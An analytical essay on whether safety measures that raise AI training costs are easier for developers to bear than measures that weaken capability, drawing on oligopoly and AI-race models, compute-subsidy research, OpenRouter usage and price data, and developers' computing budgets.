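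When three or more firms enter, each tries to avoid third place, so competition pushes them towards the highest available quality. At least two of them end up there, and none makes any money. A firm that foresees this won't enter as the third competitor if entry costs anything. So for an AI developer, a capability shortfall that moves it from second place to third could be much worse than an equal shortfall that leaves it second.

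The number of firms that survive depends on how they pay for quality. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, added a cost per unit sold that rises with quality. Suppose a product of quality 1 costs $1 to supply, a product of quality 2 costs $1.50, and each firm charges its cost. A customer with income Y gets Y − 1 from the weaker product and 2(Y − 1.5) from the better one, so everyone with an income above $2 prefers the better one. If incomes range from $3 to $6, nobody prefers the weaker product. But if the better product costs $3 to supply, customers with incomes below $5 prefer the weaker one, so it can stay in the market.

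Shaked and Sutton proved that only a limited number of distinct products can sell above cost when running costs rise so slowly with quality that all customers would rank the products in the same order if each were sold at cost. The limit depends on customers' tastes and incomes. Once the market has reached it, a larger market or lower entry costs don't make room for another firm. If customers would disagree about which product is best at cost, any number of products can coexist. Shaked and Sutton expected the limit to apply mainly where most quality improvements come from spending on research and development or other fixed costs.

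AI developers improve quality through both larger training runs and more computing power per answer. The theory implies that a capability shortfall is most dangerous when rivals gained their advantage through training, because they can offer better answers at almost the same running cost. It is less dangerous when they gained it by using more computing power per answer, because a weaker system can undercut them on price.

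The same distinction applies to subsidies. A government or parent company can keep a weaker developer in business by paying for its training, but this won't win the developer customers unless it improves the product, because otherwise neither firm's best price changes. A subsidy for serving costs lets the developer lower its price and gain customers. Training subsidies therefore help a developer whose finished product is of full quality much more than one whose safety method limits its product's capability.

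### Races for a single prize

The models above assume a lasting market in which a weaker firm can still earn money. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect something closer to a race, in which the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system gains a decisive advantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) to study how much safety each team would give up to win.

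Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

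If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Winning is the better option for the second team when s is above Δ/e. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.4 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader takes a 60% risk of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 20%.

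This model quantifies Hubinger's idea of training competitiveness, since the leader can give up no more than its lead for safety. The amount of safety a given lead allows also depends on enmity, and doubles if the rivals mind losing half as much.

Armstrong and his colleagues also examined what happens when teams know less. The table uses their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, so capability can vary twice as much as the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

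| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. More information often does too, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. And if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding competitors can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

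However, the race model can't show that extra training cost is easier to bear than weaker capability, because it subtracts safety from a team's score in the same way whether the precautions slow the team down or make its system less capable. The race also ends when one team finishes, so the model leaves out the cost of running the system for customers. It fits Kokotajlo's scenario of sudden self-improvement reasonably well, but it is a poor description of an economy in which several developers sell AI for years.

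### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers choose how much computing power to buy, and how to divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses X_p units on performance and X_s on safety, its performance p and its safety s are:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β determine how much additional computing power helps. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. The quantity s is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers.

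Weaker performance hurts a developer's chance of winning less here than in Armstrong's race, where the lower score always loses. Suppose two identical developers have β = 0.5, and one moves half of its performance budget to safety while the other changes nothing. Its performance falls to 71% of its rival's, but its chance of winning falls only from 50% to 41%. It could return to 50% by doubling its total spending on computing power, a training overhead of 100%. If computing power were half the price, its original budget would cover the doubled amount.

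That argument for subsidizing a safety-minded developer leaves out the rival's response. Jensen and his colleagues searched by computer for choices that neither developer would want to change. They found that the effect of cheaper computing power depends on θ. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power for everyone makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller.

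If both developers double their spending on performance and on safety, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by about 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by about 16% if θ is 1.5. In the second case, safety work can't keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe, so an overhead that makes computing power more expensive for every developer could reduce the risk.

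A discount for only one developer has a less predictable effect. A large enough discount brings the chance of avoiding a disaster close to 100%, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small discount can do harm, except when θ is fairly low, because the favoured developer gains too small an advantage to feel secure while the rival cuts corners to catch up. The result for large discounts also assumes that winning is worth a fixed amount. If developers valued better performance for its own sake, the favoured one might keep spending on it even with no competition.

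The effect of a discount also depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues modeled two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and considered a half-price discount for either one. When θ was moderately high, the best policy was to help the more productive developer, because a wider lead reduced the pressure on it. When θ was higher still, it was best to give no discount. When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the less productive developer was safer than helping the more productive one, because narrowing the gap gave the less productive developer less reason to cut corners.

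In Jensen and colleagues' model, helping the more careful developer, defined as the one that thinks safety is hard to achieve, often backfires. When only the winner can cause a disaster, giving the careful developer a discount is better if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two disagree only moderately, it is sometimes better to give the discount to the less careful one. When either developer can cause a disaster, even a large disagreement doesn't guarantee that helping the careful one is better.

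They then defined a careful developer as one that expects a larger loss from a disaster. In one example, it expected twice the loss that its rival did, and giving the discount to the rival was safer at every value of θ they tried. The careless developer sacrifices safety more readily than the careful one when it falls behind, and putting it ahead removes that temptation. In another example, with safety ten times easier to produce and performance half as easy, helping the careful developer was better once θ was high enough.

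Jensen reached a similar conclusion in a separate post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*. Charging the careful developer the higher price was usually safer, in one case even when that developer was also better at producing safety. He suspected that the result depended on letting losers cause disasters. In Armstrong's race, a team that knows it can't win poses no danger. In Jensen's model, such a team keeps building its system and may take more risks with it.

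These findings are about total risk, so they don't contradict the claim that a subsidized developer can afford extra training cost. A subsidy can let a careful developer use an expensive method without falling behind, but still leave the world less safe because of how its rival responds. Whether someone supports the subsidy could therefore depend on whether they want the careful developer to survive or want the fewest disasters.

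Jensen and colleagues couldn't prove most of their findings mathematically, so they checked each one at many combinations of values and accepted it if it held every time. In their model, developers can't enter or leave the race, and they buy only computing power. Each developer makes one decision, so the model leaves out training successor systems, the cost of serving users, and the chance to rebuild a lead. A result that changes direction with θ is also of limited use to a government that doesn't know θ. The paper cites some evidence that safety improves with computing power on certain tests, but there is far less research on how computing power affects safety than on how it affects performance.

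The model is more useful for testing intuitions about subsidies, and it gives good reasons to doubt that helping the careful developer always makes AI safer. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. He thought a discount conditional on a developer's behaviour, such as passing a safety audit, would probably work much better, because it would lower the cost of a safe method without also making it cheaper to skip the safety work.

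## What usage and price data show about less capable models

The claim that extra training cost is easier to bear than weaker capability assumes that a weaker product loses wherever it competes. Customers test this assumption when they choose between AI models of different quality and price. Many do so through OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface and account. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI developers charge by the million tokens.) Switching models there takes little technical work, so weaker models should lose customers more easily on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else.

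### How far most use lies below the best models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenRouter's prices and token counts with records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The OpenRouter usage figures cover 2025, and the Azure records run from July 2023 to June 2025. The paper measures quality with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding into one score. It covered only about half the models on OpenRouter, but those models handled 87% of the tokens.

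In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7. Half of all tokens went through models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% through models scoring about 0.6 or less. Demand on Azure wasn't concentrated on the most capable models either. Demirer and colleagues concluded that for many uses the extra quality of the best models did not justify their higher prices.

The gap depended on the task. Between 7 November and 6 December 2025, the models that customers used for programming scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Customers also used models far below the best for role-play, in which a model speaks as a fictional character. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, but only $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Legal users also moved quickly to new versions, so they may have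 cared about quality and found cheap models that were good enough.

Even in programming, the average token came from a model well short of the best. A developer whose safety method lowered its model's score by a few points could still have competed for customers in every category. But programming accounted for nearly half of recent use, while role-play and technology questions had about 15% each, so the largest category was also the one where customers used more capable models than in any other. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young software companies, so its data probably overstate programming's share of the wider market.

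The median score also rose quickly, from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. A model that scored 0.30 throughout would have started the year at the median and ended it below the average for translation, the least demanding category. The ten most used models in December handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February.

A model that stays a fixed distance behind the best can therefore keep customers, but one that stops improving will lose them even for easy tasks. A ceiling on capability is thus much more serious than a constant shortfall. If a safety method lowers each new model's score by 0.05 points, the developer can still sell its models every year. Models that a safety method kept from ever scoring above 0.5 would have been adequate for most uses in 2025, but might be adequate for very few two years later.

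Demirer and colleagues warn that a score increase from 0.20 to 0.21 may not be worth the same as one from 0.60 to 0.61, so the commercial value of a given gap in points may depend on where it falls on the scale.

### Cheap open-weight models in 2025

Customers who accept a weaker model usually want to pay less for it. The best evidence on how much a low price helps a weaker model comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access. Several companies often host the same open-weight model and compete on price, while a closed model usually has one seller, or a few that charge the same.

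Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones, after allowing for score and a few other features. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), a later version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, puts the difference at about 90%.

Most customers still chose closed models, though the 2025 paper gives conflicting figures. Its introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30%, but its more detailed account shows the share rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and returning to 25% by December. The fall followed the release of popular closed models from Elon Musk's xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast model for programming.

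*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares daily token counts and prices in the same marketplace from May to September 2025 with several measures of quality. These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. Closed models were about six times as expensive on average as open ones, yet they handled about 80% of the tokens and earned over 95% of the revenue. The open-weight models that customers used scored about 90% as high on GPQA as the closed ones. In one week in September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million on OpenRouter, while those of DeepSeek, the top earner among open-weight developers, earned $76,000.

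A small loss of quality could explain part of this difference, but Nagle and Yue found that quality and price together could not explain all of it. They looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open-weight model, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The savings came to between 57% and 80% of all spending on the platform, depending on how they matched the models, so at least 57% of spending went to closed models that a cheaper open-weight model had outscored on the chosen tests. Their estimate of $24.8 billion in possible savings across the whole market in 2025 is much less certain, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of that market.

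These results are mixed evidence for the claim about training cost. Open-weight models were about 10% behind and cost a sixth as much, yet earned only 4% of the revenue. This is discouraging for a developer that hopes to make up for weaker capability by cutting its price. But many customers kept paying more for a model that scored lower, so a developer that falls behind on tests doesn't necessarily lose its customers.

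Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may stay with closed models because of switching costs, trust in a brand, poor information or reluctance to use foreign models, but could not separate these causes. All four would help an established developer that adopted a safety method and slipped slightly behind its rivals, but would hurt a new developer whose safer model was a little weaker than the models its customers already used. The claim is mostly about leading developers, and for them the data weaken the premise that a weaker product loses customers.

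Another possible explanation, which both research teams acknowledge, is that the closed models were better at the customers' work in ways the tests missed. If so, customers were paying for quality, and they could have left a model that was worse in the ways they cared about. Nagle and Yue's data can't rule this out.

They expected their sample to understate customers' loyalty to closed models, because OpenRouter users are more willing than most to try alternatives. The sample leaves out organisations that run open-weight models on their own computers, but it also leaves out security-conscious firms that buy closed models directly from the developer.

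### What customers do when a better model appears

Researchers can also track how use of existing models changes when a new one comes out. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily token counts for 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell at once, while use of rival models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not among the most capable, it quickly became more popular than comparable models, but use of those models did not obviously drop.

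Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most direct test of whether customers switch to more capable models. It scored 72.9% on a coding test, against 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and cost $1.25 per million input tokens, against $3. Customers adopted it quickly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular through the end of the period. Fradkin noted that the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro limited how much each developer could use it, so some customers who wanted to switch may have been unable to.

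Use of a model can also change after a release for unrelated reasons. A large app might join OpenRouter in the same week, or the market might grow so fast that a model loses share without losing users. Fradkin's data covered only part of the market, and much of it came from programming apps and apps for talking to fictional characters.

Demirer and colleagues extended these case studies to later releases and found much the same pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet took users mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still kept substantial demand. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. So these customers were loyal to Anthropic but still wanted better models.

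A new model's nearest rival may therefore be the developer's own previous model. If a safety method made the new model weaker than the old one, customers would have little reason to upgrade, but many would probably still upgrade if the method only made the improvement smaller.

a16z's *State of AI*, an investor's summary of a study of OpenRouter users, describes something similar. Some models kept their users without leading the tests, apparently because people liked their personality or conversational style. But when a new capability changed what users could do, they switched and did not go back. Loyalty of this kind protects a developer against small differences, and it becomes a disadvantage once a rival offers something new.

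In mid-2023, more than 75% of firms in Azure's records used a single model in any given month. Two years later the figure was slightly over 50%, but most firms that used several models still sent nearly all their tokens to one of them. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation. When such a firm replaces its main model with another developer's, the original developer loses nearly all of that firm's business. However, the records include few widely used models from companies other than OpenAI, so they are better evidence that firms settle on one model than that they stay with one supplier.

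Fradkin found that popular apps spread their requests across many models. This is compatible with individual users preferring particular models, because an app can have thousands of users whose preferences differ.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a paper from New York University's Stern School of Business, examines which models customers treat as alternatives to one another. Lisk used weekly OpenRouter data from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026. Prices of individual models barely changed, so he combined each company's models into flagship, balanced and value groups, for a total of 20 products. He then estimated how demand for each product responded to price, allowing for closer competition among open-weight models, and among closed models, than between the two types.

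If the price of one product rose by 10%, use of another product in the same group (open or closed) rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. The effect within a group was about 15 times as strong (uncertainty range 10 to 49). In that period, a developer of closed models that became slightly more expensive would have lost customers mainly to other closed models rather than to cheaper open-weight ones.

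Lisk had to assume how much demand existed outside OpenRouter, but changing the assumption barely changed this result. Grouping models was a bigger compromise, because a group's average price can fall when customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no seller has changed a price. The timing of the data may matter more than either, because they end just as the open-weight part of the market began to grow very quickly.

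### The move to cheaper models in 2026

At the end of 2025, open-weight models' share of use seemed to have settled. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed 100 trillion tokens from the year to November 2025. It found that the share had reached about a third and described an equilibrium at roughly 30%.

Chinese models averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and exceeded 30% every week from 8 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which relays reporting by CNBC. An OpenRouter employee said that Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90% less than American ones. The software company Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. By June, the venture investor Tunguz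 calculated, open-weight models handled 69% of the tokens that could be assigned to either open or closed models.

*Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis of twelve months of OpenRouter data by the French business site JDN, reports that Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March 2026 and had nearly two-thirds of traffic in July. Free models did not account for the change, since free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic. Total use grew almost eighteenfold in eleven months, from about 21 trillion tokens a month to more than 380 trillion.

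The weekly figures from the autumn are similar:

| Week in 2026 | All tokens on OpenRouter (trillions) | Credited to Chinese models (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 50% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 53% |

The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the November ones from its *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The October figures come from Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, but its numbers fit the others. American models had 19 trillion tokens in the October week, and more than a third of the total was credited to neither country. The five leading Chinese models made up 82 of the 87 trillion tokens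 credited to China, so the national totals seem to include only the most popular models. Either country's share could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

A US government centre that tests AI systems judged in May that Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones, and Yicai Global describes them as leading "despite lacking in intelligent capabilities". They still received half of OpenRouter's tokens, so a weaker product does not always lose to a stronger one.

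Cheaper models have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens. If half the tokens cost 60 to 90% less than the other half, the cheaper half brings in only 9 to 29% of the revenue. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token had fallen by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models. Token counts also overstate some kinds of use, because a program that repeatedly rereads a large body of code can consume far more tokens than a person asking questions.

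A developer that relies on sales to pay for training would therefore earn much less from a popular, cheap model than its popularity suggests. A developer with a rich parent company or state backing could accept the lower income. Subsidy can make up for weaker capability as well as for extra training cost, which makes the contrast the claim depends on less clear.

The best models also kept customers. In the October week, Anthropic's new and highly capable Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth on the list with 5 trillion tokens, twice as many as the week before. But DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the most popular model, handled 41 trillion.

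Price cuts on OpenAI's models provided a rough experiment that summer. The GPT-5.6 family had three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, mid-range; and Luna, the cheapest. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own prices. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists the new prices as $2 per million input tokens for Terra and $0.20 for Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) puts the reductions at roughly 20% and 80%, and mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. With both discounts, Terra cost two-fifths of its original price and Luna a tenth.

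After the discounts, daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level, and use of Luna to 13.8 times. Use of Sol, which kept its full price, rose 11%. All three had come out on the same day in July, so Sol is a reasonable guide to how much use of Terra and Luna would have grown without the discounts. If customers' mix of input and output stayed the same, their total spending rose about 40% on Luna and more than doubled on Terra.

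Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three-quarters of the gain came from other companies' models. There was no noticeable shift from Sol to these cheaper models. Some customers evidently wanted the best model and would pay for it, but much more work went to whichever adequate model was cheapest. Sol's use also jumped when its own half-price offer began on 17 August, so even demand for the best model depended on price.

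OpenRouter counted more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the offer. In the six days after it ended, 32% were still using them, and 18% were using them at least as heavily as before. Total daily tokens were 38% higher than during the offer, so the customers who stayed must have been much larger than average. This is a weak test of loyalty because OpenAI's own price cuts remained, and Luna still cost a fifth of its launch price. Six days is also short, and OpenRouter has an interest in showing that discounts work because it takes a percentage of what customers spend.

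### Leike's 10% performance tax

We can use this evidence to check Leike's suggestion that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can easily switch suppliers. On his measure, a 10% tax makes each answer cost the developer about 10% more. The developer can raise its prices to cover this or accept a lower profit.

The price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price, determines how much use a developer would lose by raising its price. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by comparing different companies that ran the same open-weight model on the same day, which holds the model's quality constant. Their estimate from 32,539 daily observations was −1.11, so a 10% higher price would reduce use by about 10%. Lisk's estimate for his broader products was −0.78, which implies a loss of about 7%, but it changed to −1.10 under a different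 assumption about the size of the market.

A loss of 7 to 10% of use would be unwelcome but far from prohibitive. The loss is also much smaller than the standard model of competition between identical products predicts. In that model, a rival that charges a cent less takes every customer. Companies that hosted the same open-weight model often charged widely different prices, and the expensive ones still found buyers. Some of the measured response to price may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software can choose the host automatically and takes price into account.

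The estimates have limits that favour Leike's view. They describe responses over days or weeks, and Demirer and colleagues expect firms to take longer than that to decide how much AI to use overall. The figure of −1.11 could be estimated only from open-weight models, whose prices vary between hosts, so it may not apply to competition between closed models.

The cost looks higher if customers instead see the 10% as a lower test score. Across 152 models in December 2025, a model that scored 0.01 higher on the Artificial Analysis index cost about 3.9% more on average. At that rate, a model scoring 0.63 would sell for about 24% less than one scoring 0.70. After adjusting for open-weight status and other features, the discount would be about 18%. Neither figure shows what a particular developer would lose, since expensive models may differ from cheap ones in many other ways. A developer that spent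 half its original price on computing would lose nearly half its margin if it had to charge 24% less and its costs stayed the same.

The data support a milder version of Leike's warning. Customers can switch easily, as he said, and large numbers did in 2026, but much of the movement was to cheaper, less capable models. This is bad for a developer whose safety method makes each answer more expensive, and better for one whose method leaves the model slightly weaker but cheap to run.

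Leike's example of the image generator DALL·E 2, which was used less than rivals with fewer restrictions, is hard to interpret. The developers of one rival, Stable Diffusion, published its parameters, so anyone with a suitable computer could run and modify it without paying for each image. People might have chosen it for its price and the freedom to modify it as much as to avoid DALL·E 2's safety limits.

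The limits also differed from a general loss of capability, because a generator that refuses certain requests is useless to people who want those images but no worse for everyone else, while a model that is 10% weaker at everything is slightly worse for all its users. The 2025 studies and the 2026 figures don't separate these cases, because they include no pair of models that differ only in their safety training. The weaker models on OpenRouter were weaker mostly for ordinary reasons, such as being smaller or coming from developers some months behind. The data show how customers treat weak models in general, so a safety method that caused many unnecessary refusals could do more commercial damage than its test scores suggest.

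### Sales outside OpenRouter, and contests that aren't sales

OpenRouter's data excludes chatbot subscriptions such as ChatGPT's and contracts that large firms sign directly with a developer. Fradkin noted that popular programming tools such as Cursor didn't appear to use OpenRouter. JDN found that OpenAI had not been the most popular developer there in any month, probably because most of its customers buy from it directly. A bank that has spent a year fitting one company's model into its systems would presumably switch less readily than a small software company on OpenRouter. That reluctance would protect an established developer whose model is slightly less capable, and make it harder for a safer newcomer to win the bank's business.

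Military and strategic uses are harder to judge from this evidence. Weaker models sell well because many tasks only need to be done well enough. Once a translation is accurate, for example, a more capable model adds little, and the customer saves money by using the cheaper one. In a contest, how capable a system needs to be depends on the opponent. A system defending a network has to keep up with the systems attacking it, and a small shortfall could be decisive if it leaves one opening the attacker can find.

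Price would also matter much less in a conflict. Kokotajlo's warring factions would pay up to a hundred times as much for twice the intelligence, but on OpenRouter the most expensive category of work cost only about eight times as much per input token as translation. A customer who regrets choosing a model can switch the following week, but a government that loses a conflict may not get another chance. Token counts also give a role-playing conversation the same weight as a strategic decision of the same length, so even a perfect record of all AI use would reveal little about which side had won the most important contests.

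Governments also buy AI for routine work, and a ministry translating documents has the same reasons as a company to accept a cheaper model. They can also exclude foreign systems regardless of quality, which would shelter a weaker domestic developer from foreign competition for government contracts. But excluding a stronger foreign system would not stop an opponent from using it against the government.

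## What spending records show about how often training is paid for

Usage and price data are evidence of what a weaker model costs its developer. The claim also assumes that a developer pays for extra training only once. Company accounts and estimates of computing budgets are the best evidence on whether that is true.

### Where the computing budget goes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, separates the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, from the work that leads up to it. Developers also spend computing power on trial runs, generating artificial training data and models they never release. In Epoch's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' computing budgets for research and development (R&D) went on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese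 developers, disclosed their R&D computing bills when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $0.5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |

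The OpenAI row is the least direct, because OpenAI doesn't publish accounts. Epoch AI combined reports of the company's total computing bill with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run from the number of calculations it needed, typical chip efficiency during training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Some inputs were close to guesses, and MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. Z.ai's R&D bill covers only rented computing, so its true share may be lower too.

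The total cost of a training overhead therefore depends on how much of this work the method slows down. A 50% overhead on final runs alone would have cost OpenAI about $0.25 billion in 2024, or 5% of its spending on R&D computing. If the method had slowed every experiment by the same proportion as well, the cost would have been $2.5 billion. The real figure would probably lie in between, since a developer has to try a method in smaller runs before using it in a large one.

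Serving models to users takes much of the remaining budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount.

Anthropic's accounts are more detailed, because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, went on training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own model, Claude. Internal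 use includes employees' everyday work, so spending on building models is lower by an unknown amount.

Serving models accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Serving's share of OpenAI's budget rose between 2024 and 2025. The same safety method could therefore look cheap at one developer and expensive at the other.

### How often developers train from scratch

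Anthropic released at least four versions of its Opus model in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mentions in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that people disliked versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Version 5.5 followed in September. A version number doesn't show whether the developer pretrained a new base model or continued training an old one, and developers often don't say. Pretraining a new base can cost far more than fine-tuning an existing one.

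Epoch AI concluded that the final training run for GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in 2025, probably used less computing power than the run for GPT-4.5, a very large model from earlier that year. OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training. Scaling up those stages on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and computing power, and Epoch thought market pressure had made OpenAI unwilling to wait.

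Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes this as unusual, since earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. If he is right, one of the most expensive pretraining runs of its time didn't produce the best model for coding, the most valuable category of use. That is a reason to be cautious about assuming a developer can always make up for lost capability with a bigger run.

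Epoch expected OpenAI's spending on R&D computing to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run cost less. Epoch also expected the next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A developer pays for each training run once, but by the time it has finished paying for one, it is already paying for experiments for the next.

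### The same example over several models

The break-even example compared a safety method that adds $0.5 billion to the cost of a training run with one that weakens the model, so that it needs 30% more computing power for each answer. For a developer that spends $5 billion a year on serving, close to Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, the second method adds $1.5 billion a year. The table compares the two methods, in billions of dollars a year, for a developer that pretrains one new base model each year and releases any other models as updates to it.

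| New models a year | Overhead on every model | Overhead on the base model only | Full overhead on the base model, a tenth as much on each update | Extra serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

If every model incurs the full overhead, the weaker model costs three times as much as the overhead with one release a year, the same with three, and half as much with six. If the overhead applies only to the base model, the weaker model costs three times as much regardless of the number of updates. With six releases a year, the two would cost the same only if the overhead on each update reached $0.2 billion, or 40% of the overhead on the base model.

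Which column applies depends on the method. Removing dangerous material from pretraining data affects only the base model, but the developer usually has to repeat safety fine-tuning or inspections of the finished model for each update. When a developer moves computing power from pretraining to the later stages, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, methods that slow those stages cost more.

A developer could save money by releasing fewer models, but it would have less to offer customers like those on OpenRouter, who switch quickly to new models.

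Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check without counting models. In the first half of 2026, it spent at an annual rate of $4.8 billion on serving customers and about $11.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Needing 30% more computing power per answer would add about $1.4 billion a year. A 50% overhead from the safety method would add $0.6 billion if it applied only to final runs and these made up a tenth of the $11.9 billion, as at OpenAI in 2024. It would add $5.9 billion if it applied to the full amount. The two disadvantages would cost the same if the overhead applied to about a quarter of the $11.9 billion. On the figures for the first half of 2025, that share was about half.

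The training overhead became harder to justify at Anthropic within a year because spending on R&D grew about twice as fast as spending on serving. The threshold is approximate, since the one-tenth figure comes from another company and an earlier year, and internal use of Claude inflates the R&D figure.

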